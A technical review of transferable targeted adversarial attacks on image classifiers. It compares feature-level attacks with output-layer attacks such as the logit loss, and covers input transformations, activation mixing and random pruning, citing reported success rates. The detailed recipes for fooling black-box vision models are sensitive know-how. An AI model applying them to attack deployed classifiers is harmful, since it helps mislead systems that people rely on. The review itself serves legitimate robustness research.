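Robust features are a simpler explanation for part of the relabelling result. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that they leak into the randomly relabelled pictures and can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The version with shifted labels is more reliable evidence because its robust features point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one classifier without using any real property of the data. They do not transfer, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. This matters for transfer attacks because a perturbation can reach a low loss on the surrogate whether or not it uses real properties of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues for counting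 these two kinds of perturbation separately, and uses a group of networks to measure how far a perturbation manipulates non-robust features.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on pictures whose robust features pointed to the wrong classes, then tested it on pictures in which only robust features were useful. It got 22% to 24% right, compared with 11% expected by chance among nine classes. It could do this only if the features it had learned overlapped with robust ones. This overlap is also why the researchers recommend surrogates with some adversarial training.

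In the reply most relevant to the turning point, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures that held only non-robust features. On a small version of ImageNet, networks trained on these pictures with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary pictures. The figure was only 7.4% for contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture. Their adversarial examples also transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3 when all three had learned from labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s trained by different methods.

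Inkawhich and colleagues compared only networks trained on labelled images, though not always with the same set of labels. The networks' middle-layer features may therefore reflect that kind of training more than the data, and the experiments can't separate the two effects.

Another candidate, besides the theory of non-robust features, is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with each other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to this interference. In toy models, changing the amount of packing changed how robust the model was. Gorton and Lewis note that researchers still do not agree on the basic mechanism.

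### Changing the activations instead of the picture

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a network's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two networks' representations are aligned. This seems at first to contradict the case for feature attacks.

Their proof uses two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. The first turns a picture into H activations φ(x) and multiplies them by weights w:

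f(x) = w · φ(x).

Suppose one network has activations φ(x) and weights w, and a second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, including perturbed ones. Any perturbation that fools one network therefore also fools the other.

Now add a perturbation d directly to the activations. The first network's output changes by w · d. The second network's changes by

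(Qᵀw) · d = w · (Qd),

which is generally a different number. With two activations and w = (1, 0), the perturbation d = (1, 0) raises the first network's output by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, the second network's weights are (0, −1), and the same d does nothing.

For a given length, d has the largest effect when it points along w. The fraction of that effect that carries over to the second network is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, this cosine averages zero and is negative half the time. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 activations to its final layer. With that many, the cosine's typical size is about 0.018, and the chance that it is above 0.1 or below −0.1 is at most about 1 in 14,000.

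Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and differing only in their random seeds. They used between one and seven of the networks to compute a single perturbation that would make 20 pictures of one class be classified as another. Perturbations added to the pictures worked nearly as well on the remaining networks, but those added to a hidden layer's activations hardly worked except on the networks used to compute them. Making the hidden-layer perturbations larger strengthened the attack on those networks but didn't improve transfer, and neither did using more networks. Some attacks transferred partly, but only at the first layer they tried, perhaps because the networks' representations were still similar there.

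None of this refutes feature attacks, because FDA and its relatives never insert anything into the victim's activations. They use a hidden layer of the surrogate to compute the loss, then change the pixels, and the victim computes its own features from the altered picture. In Gupta and colleagues' two-network example, such an attack would transfer perfectly. Suppose that a small classifier g recognises fire trucks from the first network's activations. A classifier that first applies Q would do the same for the second network, and

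g(Q · Q⁻¹φ(x + δ)) = g(φ(x + δ)).

If the middle layers of two networks differed only by a rotation, a picture that looks like a fire truck in one would look equally like one in the other, although the individual activations could be completely different. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. A feature attack can fail to produce the target class when the victim has no counterpart to the features it changed.

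## Do feature attacks still win when output-layer attacks run for hundreds of steps?

FDA's large lead came from tests in which every attack ran for ten steps. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues argued that output-layer attacks need far more. With varied inputs, a simpler loss and 300 steps, they reached success rates similar to FDA's without training anything. Other researchers have since obtained nearly the same rates for these long attacks. The evidence that they do about as well as FDA is much weaker, because the direct comparison covers only one unusual setting.

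### Twenty steps or three hundred

Researchers usually ran targeted attacks for 20 steps or fewer, a limit they kept from work on untargeted attacks, which reach their best transfer rate within a few steps. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted transfer keeps rising long past 20 steps. If two attacks are still improving when the test stops, their order may change in a longer run. A real attacker also has little reason to stop early, since 300 steps took about three seconds per image on one graphics card.

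Comparing attacks after even 100 steps can be misleading. *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2024) tracks its attacks over 500 steps. With the loss that Zhao and colleagues recommend, the paper's new method is slightly behind an older one at 100 steps but overtakes it later.

Zhao and colleagues also criticized earlier targeted tests for using momentum without the other add-ons. The FDA papers did this, though Li and colleagues had used diverse inputs (DI) in their 2020 ensemble tests. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, only DI helped much by itself, but combining it with momentum and smoothing (TI) worked best. They suggest that DI works better than smoothing because it draws a new random size and position at every step, while smoothing applies the same blur each time.

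*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern at much lower success rates. From VGG19 to DenseNet-121, a momentum attack reached the target on 0.9% of pictures and a DI attack on 3.1%. Adding smoothing to the DI attack lowered its rate to 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues used a small blur, which suits undefended victims better, and this may be why smoothing did no harm in their tests.

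The extra steps probably correct the direction in which each pixel value moves. With DI, every gradient comes from a differently resized copy of the picture, so a long run takes hundreds of copies into account. The extra steps don't take the picture any further from the original. Zhao and colleagues moved each pixel value by 2 levels per step with a budget of 16, so a value can reach its limit in eight steps. Changing the step size to anything from 1 to 5 levels made little difference.

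More steps do not help with every surrogate. Weng and colleagues found that attacks overfit after about 20 steps when computed on a vision transformer, a classifier that treats a picture as a sequence of patches. Transfer to another transformer stayed under 3%.

### A loss without rivals

Zhao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the *logit loss*, which is just the target's logit with its sign reversed:

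L(x, t) = −z_t(x).

Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is always −1, so unlike that of cross-entropy it doesn't shrink as the attack succeeds. Zhao and colleagues credit this for the steady progress of their attack. But since the steps use only the gradient's sign, its direction is again the better explanation. To lower its loss, each attack moves along

- cross-entropy: ∇z_t − Σ_(i≠t) q_i · ∇z_i
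- logit loss: ∇z_t

where q_i is rival i's share of the probability that the surrogate doesn't give to the target. The logit attack spends none of its budget on pushing down the surrogate's leading rivals.

In the toy classifier from the section on output-layer attacks, the fire truck's logit depends on the pixel values a, b and c but not on d, so the logit attack doesn't change d. After one step of this attack, the classifier outputs "fire truck" with a probability of 45%. The cross-entropy attack needs two steps to get that output, and by then both attacks have produced the same picture. In a third step, cross-entropy lowers d to reduce the swan's score, which raises the fire truck's probability from 81% to 88%, while the logit attack makes no further changes. Cross-entropy thus does better on the surrogate, but the extra gain transfers only if the victim's scores depend on d in a similar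 way.

Attacking logits directly was not new. The Carlini–Wagner loss, a standard choice when the attacker can see inside the network, compares the target with its strongest rival:

L(x, t) = max(max_(i≠t) z_i − z_t, −K).

The constant K sets how far the target's logit must lead before the attack stops. Zhao and colleagues tried several values of K, and also removed it, but the logit loss did much better than the Carlini–Wagner loss every time. The Carlini–Wagner attack improved slowly and at first trailed even cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and interferes with raising the target's logit. The Carlini–Wagner loss also suppresses only one rival class at each step. That class may change between steps and need not be the target's strongest rival on the victim model.

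Other results suggest that suppressing rival classes can help. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) argues that the plain logit loss may let the original class's logit rise along with the target's, and proposes a balanced loss that includes both logits. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* tests an attack that pushes down all the high-confidence labels. When images were crafted on ResNet-50 for 200 steps and tested on DenseNet-121, this attack reached the target on 74.3% of them, compared with 70.0% for the logit loss. The Carlini–Wagner loss may fall short because it focuses on a single rival.

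### What the longer runs achieved

Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from the 2017 contest with their supplied target labels and a budget of 16 levels. The table shows targeted success rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps. All the attacks in it use momentum, smoothing and DI.

| Surrogate | Victim | Cross-entropy: 20 / 100 / 300 | Logit loss: 20 / 100 / 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
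| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1% | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 7.7 / 10.8 / 10.9% | 13.5 / 35.3 / 38.7% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6% | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1% | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2% |
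| Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | 0.6 / 2.1 / 2.4% | 0.8 / 1.6 / 2.9% |
| Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9% | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3% |

For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two losses' success rates differ by only 2 percentage points after 20 steps but by 30 after 300. A researcher who stopped at 20 steps would have had little reason to prefer the logit loss. Weng and colleagues repeated the test five times with the same code, and after 300 steps the success rate averaged 71.8% with the logit loss and 42.7% with the other.

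More steps and a better loss help much less when the surrogate is poor. Cross-entropy never reached 1% success from VGG-16, and neither loss got beyond 5.3% from Inception v3. Zhao and colleagues think that the skip connections in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 help, which would explain the poor results from VGG-16. FDA also transferred poorly from VGG19, so the problem is probably the surrogate, not the layer that supplies the loss. Inception v3 was also the hardest victim to attack, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the reason is its unusual design, which has filters of several sizes side by side and two auxiliary classifiers.

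An attacker can also change how the surrogate is trained. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, trained surrogates to resist very small perturbations, which substantially improved targeted transfer for both output-layer and feature attacks. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, training ResNet-50 in a similar way raised the logit attack's success against Inception v3 from 9.1% to 26.1% but lowered it against VGG-16 from 61.9% to 55.9%.

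### Several surrogates and distant targets

Attacks on ensembles gained even more from extra steps. Zhao and colleagues took three ResNets and three networks from the Inception family, attacked five at a time and tested the resulting images on the sixth. Between 20 and 100 steps, the average success rate rose from 51.6% to 87.7% for cross-entropy and from 57.8% to 88.1% for the logit loss. Longer runs with DI might therefore have reversed the earlier result that FDA on one network beat attacks on ensembles of up to five.

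The logit loss and cross-entropy ended up level because every victim was closely related to models among the surrogates, which made the test easy. Zhao and colleagues then used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3, crafting the attack on three and testing it on the fourth. Both losses did much better than with one surrogate, and the logit loss outperformed cross-entropy by a wide margin.

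The choice of target can hide the difference between losses in the same way. In the test by target rank described earlier, the success rate with cross-entropy fell from 89.9% for the highest-ranked wrong class to 25.1% for the lowest-ranked. With the logit loss, it started slightly lower, at 83.8%, but fell only to 52.8%. The original class may be the main obstacle when the target ranks high, so lowering its score is worthwhile, whereas a low-ranked target probably needs much more positive evidence in the image.

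Weng and colleagues also repeated this test and found almost the same rates for the logit loss, but only 7.0% for cross-entropy with the lowest-ranked target. Their cross-entropy figures look too low, because they report 23.7% for the class ranked 500th, about the average rank of a random target, but 42.7% for random targets. Both teams found the logit loss much better for distant targets, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

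### Logit calibration

For some surrogates, another loss works better than the logit loss. In the temperature test described earlier, Weng and colleagues divided all logits by a constant T before computing cross-entropy, which they call *logit calibration*. T = 5 gave better results than either extreme. At T = 5, a lead of 50 logits has the same effect on the probabilities as a lead of 10 without rescaling, so the target's lead can grow much further before the attack levels off.

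The logit loss is nearly a special case of this method. At a very high temperature, each of the 1,000 classes gets about a thousandth of the probability, and the attack follows the gradient of the target's logit minus the average gradient of all the logits. That average is almost zero because the final layer's weights for the different classes nearly cancel out, so the attack moves in almost the same direction as it would with the logit loss. A moderate temperature still pushes down the logits of the highest-scoring other classes, but keeps one or two of them from dominating the gradient.

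The best T depends on the surrogate, so Weng and colleagues also tried a version that sets itself. It divides every logit by the gap between the two highest:

z̃_i = z_i / (z_1st − z_2nd).

Once the target class has the highest score, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is exactly 1. Its probability therefore stays below 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, so the other classes always keep some weight.

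A third version uses the angle between the picture's final features and the target's weights. If φ(x) stands for the list of averages that enters the final layer (2,048 of them in ResNet-50) and W_t for the weights that turn them into the target's logit, the loss is

L(x, t) = −(W_t · φ(x)) / (‖W_t‖ · ‖φ(x)‖).

An attack can raise an ordinary logit by making all the features larger, which may raise other classes' logits too. Dividing the logit by the length of φ(x) cancels the effect of this scaling, so the attack has to turn the features towards the target. This is close to a feature attack, although it uses the last layer of features, while FDA worked best with middle layers.

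These are the targeted success rates after 300 steps:

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 43.5% | 11.6% |
| Temperature 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 6.9% |
| Gap between top two | 76.5% | 47.2% | 12.0% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 47.8% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 5 and angle together | 82.4% | 61.9% | 2.3% |

The combination is clearly the best on the two stronger surrogates but almost useless on VGG-16, and Weng and colleagues don't explain why. The self-adjusting version is the safest choice across surrogates but did badly with distant targets. For the lowest-ranked class it reached 23.0%, against 52.4% for the logit loss and 66.3% for the angle.

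### FDA without a perturbation budget

Zhao and colleagues could not run FDA because Inkawhich and colleagues had not released the code, so they repeated a side experiment from the 2020 paper. The attacker starts from random noise instead of a photograph, may change the pixels without limit, and takes 200 steps towards a random target. Inkawhich and colleagues used 4,000 images per attack. They left out momentum because it made the results worse, and Zhao and colleagues did the same.

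| Attack | Test | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Inkawhich and colleagues | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| FDA, four layers + cross-entropy | Inkawhich and colleagues | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy | Zhao and colleagues | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Poincaré distance and triplet loss | Zhao and colleagues | 88.1% | 67.8% |
| Logit loss | Zhao and colleagues | 84.1% | 74.2% |

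All three output-layer attacks in the later test did better than FDA, but the two cross-entropy rows are more informative. Both attacks used the same loss and number of steps, without momentum, yet the later one succeeded seven to nine times as often. The main known difference is that Zhao and colleagues used DI and smoothing, and their own test of these add-ons suggests that DI was responsible for the higher success rate. FDA used neither, so the experiment shows that an output-layer attack with DI can beat a feature attack without it. Adding DI to FDA might have raised its success rate too.

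Zhao and colleagues chose this setting partly because it removes the influence of the original picture and the budget, but its results may not hold under a budget. The Poincaré loss beat the logit loss in this setting when attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Under the usual 16-level budget, it succeeded 54.7% of the time after 300 steps, compared with 72.5% for the logit loss.

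The conclusion was worded more strongly in the published version, but the evidence about FDA stayed the same. According to the abstract of the first version, from December 2020, the logit attack performed comparably to the state of the art. According to the published abstract, its results were even better. The FDA figures are identical in the May 2021 and final versions. The final version adds a test with a smaller budget against a different method, which trains a network to generate the perturbations.

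### Why 57.9% and 72.5% are not comparable

With the usual budget, the best FDA attack reached the target on 57.9% of pictures from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and the logit attack later reached it on 72.5%. It is tempting to conclude that the output layer won. The two tests differ in almost everything except the networks and the budget:

| | Inkawhich and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
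| Steps | 10 | 300 |
| Add-ons | Momentum | Momentum, smoothing, DI |
| Pictures | 15,000 validation photographs | 1,000 contest pictures |
| Targets | Five random ones per picture | One supplied with each picture |
| Filter | Surrogate and victim both right beforehand | None described |
| Extra training | Small classifiers on labelled photographs | None |

Even if we ignore these differences, neither attack wins consistently. From DenseNet-121, ten steps of FDA reached 50.1% on ResNet-50 and 48.0% on VGG-16, while 300 steps of the logit attack reached 43.7% and 38.7%. But from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the logit attack reached 62.7% and FDA reached 43.5%.

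The comparison does support two narrower conclusions. FDA makes much faster progress per step, since the logit attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 had reached only 29.3% after 20 steps. The output layer also can't by itself explain the very low rates of the 2020 baselines. Much of its apparent weakness came from running short attacks on unvaried images, since attacks with the same cross-entropy loss reached 26.9% instead of 3.0% with ten more steps and the other two add-ons.

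FDA is faster per picture, but it first has to train classifiers for each target class. By the figures given earlier, training five small classifiers for one target class means processing about 2.6 million images, or about 500,000 if the classifiers share their passes through the surrogate. The longer output-layer attack needs 290 more steps per picture than FDA. If processing a training image takes about as much compute as an attack step, FDA uses less compute overall only after roughly 2,000 to 9,000 pictures with the same target.

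### Feature steps after a long output-layer attack

A fair test would run FDA and the logit loss on the same images, with the same add-ons, for several hundred steps, but none of the papers discussed here includes one. The closest is in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, which tests whether a few feature steps can improve an image that has already been through a long output-layer attack. It compares attacks that took 200 steps on the output with attacks that took 160 steps on the output and then 10 on the features at the end of the surrogate's third block, where FDA had also worked well in DenseNet-121.

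The method for these last steps, called feature-space fine-tuning, needs no extra photographs. The attacker covers random parts of the attacked picture, computes how strongly each feature affects the target's logit, and averages over many such copies to get an importance w_i^t. The attacker does the same for the original class on the untouched photograph, which gives w_i^o, and then changes the picture to maximise

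Σ_i (w_i^t − 0.2 · w_i^o) · f_i(x + δ),

where f_i is the value of feature i. These are the targeted success rates:

| Surrogate | Victim | Cross-entropy: output only | Cross-entropy: feature steps last | Logit loss: output only | Logit loss: feature steps last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 60.4% | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 30.5% | 49.3% | 61.9% | 64.1% |
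| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 19.0% | 45.3% | 42.6% | 56.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 11.3% | 34.8% | 37.1% | 49.3% |

Both groups used momentum, smoothing and DI in their output steps, and neither trained anything, so those factors can't explain the gains. Fewer output steps can't explain them either. This is the best evidence that using middle layers still helps after a long run. However, the gain is much smaller with the logit loss (2 to 14 points) than with cross-entropy (16 to 26 points). A better output loss apparently provides part of what the feature steps would add. The random covering may also contribute to the gains, since it is another way to vary the image.

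Feature steps of this kind depend heavily on where they start. An older method, the intermediate level attack, takes an existing adversarial image and pushes its features further in the direction they have already moved. After a long cross-entropy attack from ResNet-50, it raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 to 61.9%. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), the same method fooled DenseNet-121 on 95.0% of images but reached the target on only 2.8%. This is probably because the starting images had little of the target class in them, and the method can strengthen a direction but cannot find the right one. FDA's trained classifiers supply a direction towards the target, which may be why FDA did so well in ten steps.

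## What is gained by varying the image, the features or the weights while keeping an output-layer loss?

The long output-layer attacks owe much of their success to diverse inputs, which give the surrogate a slightly different picture at every step. Most of the methods that followed keep a loss on the surrogate's logits and look for something better to vary. Leaving out momentum and smoothing, one step of such an attack is

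x_(n+1) = Clip(x_n − α · sign(∇L(F_n(T_n(x_n)), t))).

T_n is a random change to the image, and F_n is the surrogate, which may also be randomly changed. The diverse inputs method varies only T_n. Later methods also vary the activations or weights of F_n.

### Rescaling the picture

In its usual form, DI enlarges a picture by at most a tenth. An attacker could also rotate the picture, shift its colours or distort it. Researchers have mostly chosen among such changes by testing them on victims, which a real attacker can't do. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) chose among them using two measurements that need only the surrogate.

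*Self-alignment* measures how well a transformation undoes overfitting. Liu, Peng and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures on ResNet-50 without varying the input, so the results fitted that network far too closely. They then transformed each attacked picture x′, found the 100 other pictures with the most similar features, and compared this list with the list for the clean original x:

self-alignment = average of |N(T(x′)) ∩ N(x)| / 100,

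where N is the list of 100 neighbours. If an attacked goose photograph keeps 35 of its original neighbours, it contributes 0.35. Two random lists would share about 10.

Without a transformation, the score was 0.10, no better than chance. The victims' features had changed much less (0.32 by the same measure), because the attack had little effect on them. On clean pictures, the surrogate and the victims agreed fairly well, at 0.42. A transformation that moves the surrogate's features back towards those of the clean picture should therefore also move them towards the victims' features, and a gradient computed with that transformation should transfer better.

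Of the 12 basic transformations, scaling raised the score most and over the widest range of strengths. It also worked best in complete attacks. With 900 steps and random scaling as the only transformation, the attack reached the target on 58.0% of images, averaged over 14 victim models. Shearing, the next best transformation, gave 48.8%.

*Self-transferability* turns the surrogate into a stand-in victim by placing a transformation in front of it. The score is the average rise in the target's probability,

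p_t(T(x′)) − p_t(T(x)),

over many pictures and strengths of T. Attacks that held up against one geometric transformation usually held up against the others, but this revealed little about how they would fare against colour changes. Adding rotation to scaling would therefore be largely redundant, while adding colour changes would not. Liu, Peng and colleagues picked the five changes whose scores correlated least with those for scaling: flips, brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

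Their method, S4ST, applies one of these five to the picture at each step and rescales the picture in six blocks. Nine times out of ten, it draws a factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7 for a block. At a factor of 1.5, it crops a patch two thirds as wide and high as the block and enlarges it to fill the block. At 0.6, it shrinks the block and pads it with zeros. The loss is Weng and colleagues' calibrated cross-entropy. An automatic search tried 100 combinations of settings on 50 pictures and kept the one with the best self-transferability. The search took about two and a quarter hours and used no victim model.

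These are the average targeted success rates from ResNet-50 after 900 steps, over seven convolutional networks and seven vision transformers:

| What varies | Success | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| Scale of the whole picture | 58.2% | 1.24 |
| Scale, plus colours and flips | 76.8% | 1.40 |
| Scale in separate blocks | 74.3% | 1.31 |
| All of these | 83.0% | 1.45 |

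The full method reached 92.3% on the convolutional networks and 73.8% on the transformers. Much of the gain comes from widening DI's range, which earlier work had set too low. Standard DI reached 22.4% in this test, and widening its range alone raised that to 36.6%. Combining DI with a variant that shrinks the picture reached 56.8%.

### Why scaling?

Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute the advantage to how vision models are usually trained. Most learn from random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a photograph's area and are enlarged to a standard size. Networks with quite different architectures therefore all learn to recognise objects at many scales, and a perturbation that still works after rescaling relies on something they share.

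To test this, they compared three ResNet-50s: one trained with the usual crops, one with milder crops and one with none. Their accuracies on ordinary validation photographs were 76.1%, 75.2% and 69.0%. The weaker the cropping, the worse the network was as a surrogate and the harder it was to fool as a victim. The surrogate result could be due to lower accuracy, since the network trained without crops was also less accurate. Lower accuracy is a harder way to explain the victim result, but a network trained differently from the surrogate may share fewer features with it and so be harder to fool.

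Scaling was still among the best ways to vary the image on the surrogate trained without crops, where neither explanation should apply. Random cropping can therefore explain only part of scaling's success. Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute the rest to the photographs themselves, which show objects at many sizes.

### Putting the target in several places

A victim's decision may also depend on a different part of the image than the surrogate's decision does. *Everywhere Attack* measures this with attention maps, which mark the regions that contribute most to a class score. After a cross-entropy attack on VGG-16, the surrogate's regions for the target class covered only 38% of ResNet-50's.

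To build evidence for the target in many places, the attacker cuts the picture into a 4 by 4 grid at each of 200 steps, picks nine of the 16 blocks at random, and places each on an otherwise blank picture. The gradient comes from these nine pictures and the whole one together, so each block has to produce the target label on its own. Coverage of ResNet-50's regions rose to 65%. When the starting picture was plain grey and the target was "chickadee", the ordinary logit attack produced a perturbation with one large bird, and the new version produced one with at least four small birds.

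From ResNet-50, this raised the logit attack's average success over four victims from 38.6% to 49.7%, but each step processed ten pictures instead of the ordinary attack's one. A test with a 3 by 3 grid suggests that the extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain. The attacker used all nine blocks every time, which took the same computation but removed the randomness, and transfer was worse. The blocks were also larger, but changing their size with grids of 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 made little difference.

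### Mixing in other pictures' activations

Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, argued that an attack may strongly raise a few features because the surrogate responds to them, even though the victim hardly does. Their method, Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), disturbs the surrogate's features during the attack so that raising only a few of them is not enough.

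Before the attack starts, the attacker passes a batch of clean pictures through the surrogate and stores their activations. CFM does this at the final layer and at the deeper convolutional layers, where the feature maps have shrunk to a sixteenth of the picture's size or less. At every step, each of these layers has a 10% chance of mixing stored activations into the current ones:

f′_c = (1 − α_c) · f_c + α_c · s_c.

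Here f_c is feature map c for the image being attacked, s_c is the same map for a random clean image from the batch, and α_c is a random number between 0 and 0.75, drawn separately for each map. The loss is still the logit loss.

Suppose a feature map that responds to ladders has the value 8 at some position in the attacked goose picture and 0 in the clean picture. With α_c = 0.5, the later layers receive 4. This also halves the gradient that flows back through the map, so for this step the attack relies more on other features that suggest a fire truck. The next step disturbs other layers and maps.

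The stored activations may come from the goose photograph itself, which pulls the surrogate back towards "goose", or from another picture, which pulls it towards a third class. Byun and colleagues tested these effects on ten victim models that are difficult to attack, using a slightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Full CFM reached the target on 61.9% of pictures. Using only each picture's own clean activations gave 55.7%, and mixing in activations from other pictures under attack gave 59.2%. Admix, an older method that mixes the pictures instead of their activations, reached 37.0%. Whether a method mixed pictures or activations evidently mattered more than which picture the activations came from.

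With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM averaged a 72.0% success rate over nine other convolutional networks after 300 steps, compared with 44.0% for the same attack without the mixing. Byun and colleagues report higher averages, 74.6% and 49.4%, because they include the surrogate itself. CFM needs a few other photographs but no labels or training, and a batch of five worked about as well as a batch of 20.

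Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, added a disturbance that learns to oppose the attack:

min over x′, max over Δ: L(F(x′; Δ), t),

where Δ is a set of changes to the surrogate's activations. While the attacker changes the picture to lower the loss, Δ changes to raise it, and a single backward pass supplies both gradients. The added benefit may be small. In a later comparison with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, five transformers and an image-and-text model called CLIP as victims, and equal computation, this version averaged 33.3% and CFM 32.2%.

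### Finishing in a middle layer

Feature-space fine-tuning, the method from the previous section that ends a long output-layer attack with ten steps in a middle layer, changes the loss as well. By definition those ten steps are a feature attack, but their direction comes from the output, because they maximise a weighted sum of features whose weights are averaged gradients of logits. For small changes around features f⁰,

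z_t(f) ≈ z_t(f⁰) + Σ_i (∂z_t/∂f_i) · (f_i − f⁰_i),

so raising the weighted sum is close to raising the target's logit, with the upper layers replaced by a fixed linear rule. Because that rule is an average over many partly covered copies, it should depend less on how those layers respond to one particular picture.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* improves on this by averaging the successive versions of the picture. During fine-tuning, the picture tends to circle the edge of a region where the attack works well, and the average lies nearer the centre. The attacker discards the first few versions, then gives each remaining one 0.8 times the weight of the next. Averaging, together with some changes to how the method covers and smooths, raised the fine-tuned logit attack's success rate by about 3 points when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and by about 5 from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

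Feature fine-tuning does not always help. With a slightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, plain fine-tuning raised the logit attack's success on VGG-16 from 55.9% to 61.5% but lowered it on DenseNet-121 from 78.6% to 76.0%. Zeng, Chen and Peng also warn in *TA feature FT*, the notes to their code, that the result depends mainly on the attack that supplies the starting image. They recommend comparing each attack with and without fine-tuning, rather than comparing fine-tuning with rival attacks.

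### Switching off weights at random

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, argue that existing attacks depend on a tiny share of the surrogate's parameters. They estimated the importance of each parameter θ_i for a finished adversarial example as

(θ_i · ∂L/∂θ_i)²,

which approximates how much the loss would change without it. Then they removed the most important 0.5% from ResNet-50 and tested the examples on what was left. DI's success on its own surrogate fell from 98.2% to 16.0%, and CFM's from 98.0% to 51.3%. Removing the least important 0.5% made almost no difference.

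This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network without its most important parameters may work badly on any picture. If those parameters were only quirks of the surrogate, an attacker could improve transfer by removing them during the attack. Su and colleagues tried this, and average success fell from 42.0% without pruning to 38.9% when they removed 0.001% and to 0.2% when they removed 1%. The differences between attacks are better evidence, since the attacks that transferred well generally also lost less when the important parameters were removed.

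RaPA therefore removes parameters at random. For every gradient, it sets each parameter in the surrogate's normalisation and fully connected layers to zero with a small probability p (5% for ResNet-50). It computes the gradient of the logit loss on a randomly resized picture, repeats this with four new random selections, and averages the five gradients before taking the usual step with momentum. The attack runs for 1,000 steps.

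Su and colleagues justify this with an approximation to the average loss over all random selections:

E[L] ≈ L + (p(1 − p)/2) · Σ_i θ_i² · ∂²L/∂θ_i².

They interpret the added sum as a penalty that makes the attack spread its reliance over more parameters. The derivation is loose because it treats the average change in each parameter as zero. That change is actually −pθ_i, so the derivation leaves out a term of the same order in p as the one it keeps. The penalty also disappears if the logit is a linear function of the parameters. Suppose one parameter contributes 10 to the target's logit in one attack, and ten parameters contribute 1 each in another. With p = 5%, both logits average 9.5, so the average logit loss is the same for both attacks. The loss can favor the second attack only through the network's nonlinear parts.

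The choice of layers suggests a simpler explanation. These are the average success rates over 16 networks, ResNet-50 included:

| Layers with random pruning | Success |
|---|---|
| Fully connected only | 41.1% |
| Convolutional only | 65.1% |
| Normalisation only | 72.1% |
| Normalisation and fully connected | 72.4% |
| All three | 69.2% |

Normalisation layers hold only about 0.2% of ResNet-50's parameters but account for nearly all of RaPA's benefit. Such a layer rescales each feature map, multiplies it by one learned weight and adds another. Setting the multiplier to zero replaces the whole map with a constant. In ResNet-50, RaPA therefore works mostly by removing random feature maps, which is similar to CFM's mixing of feature maps.

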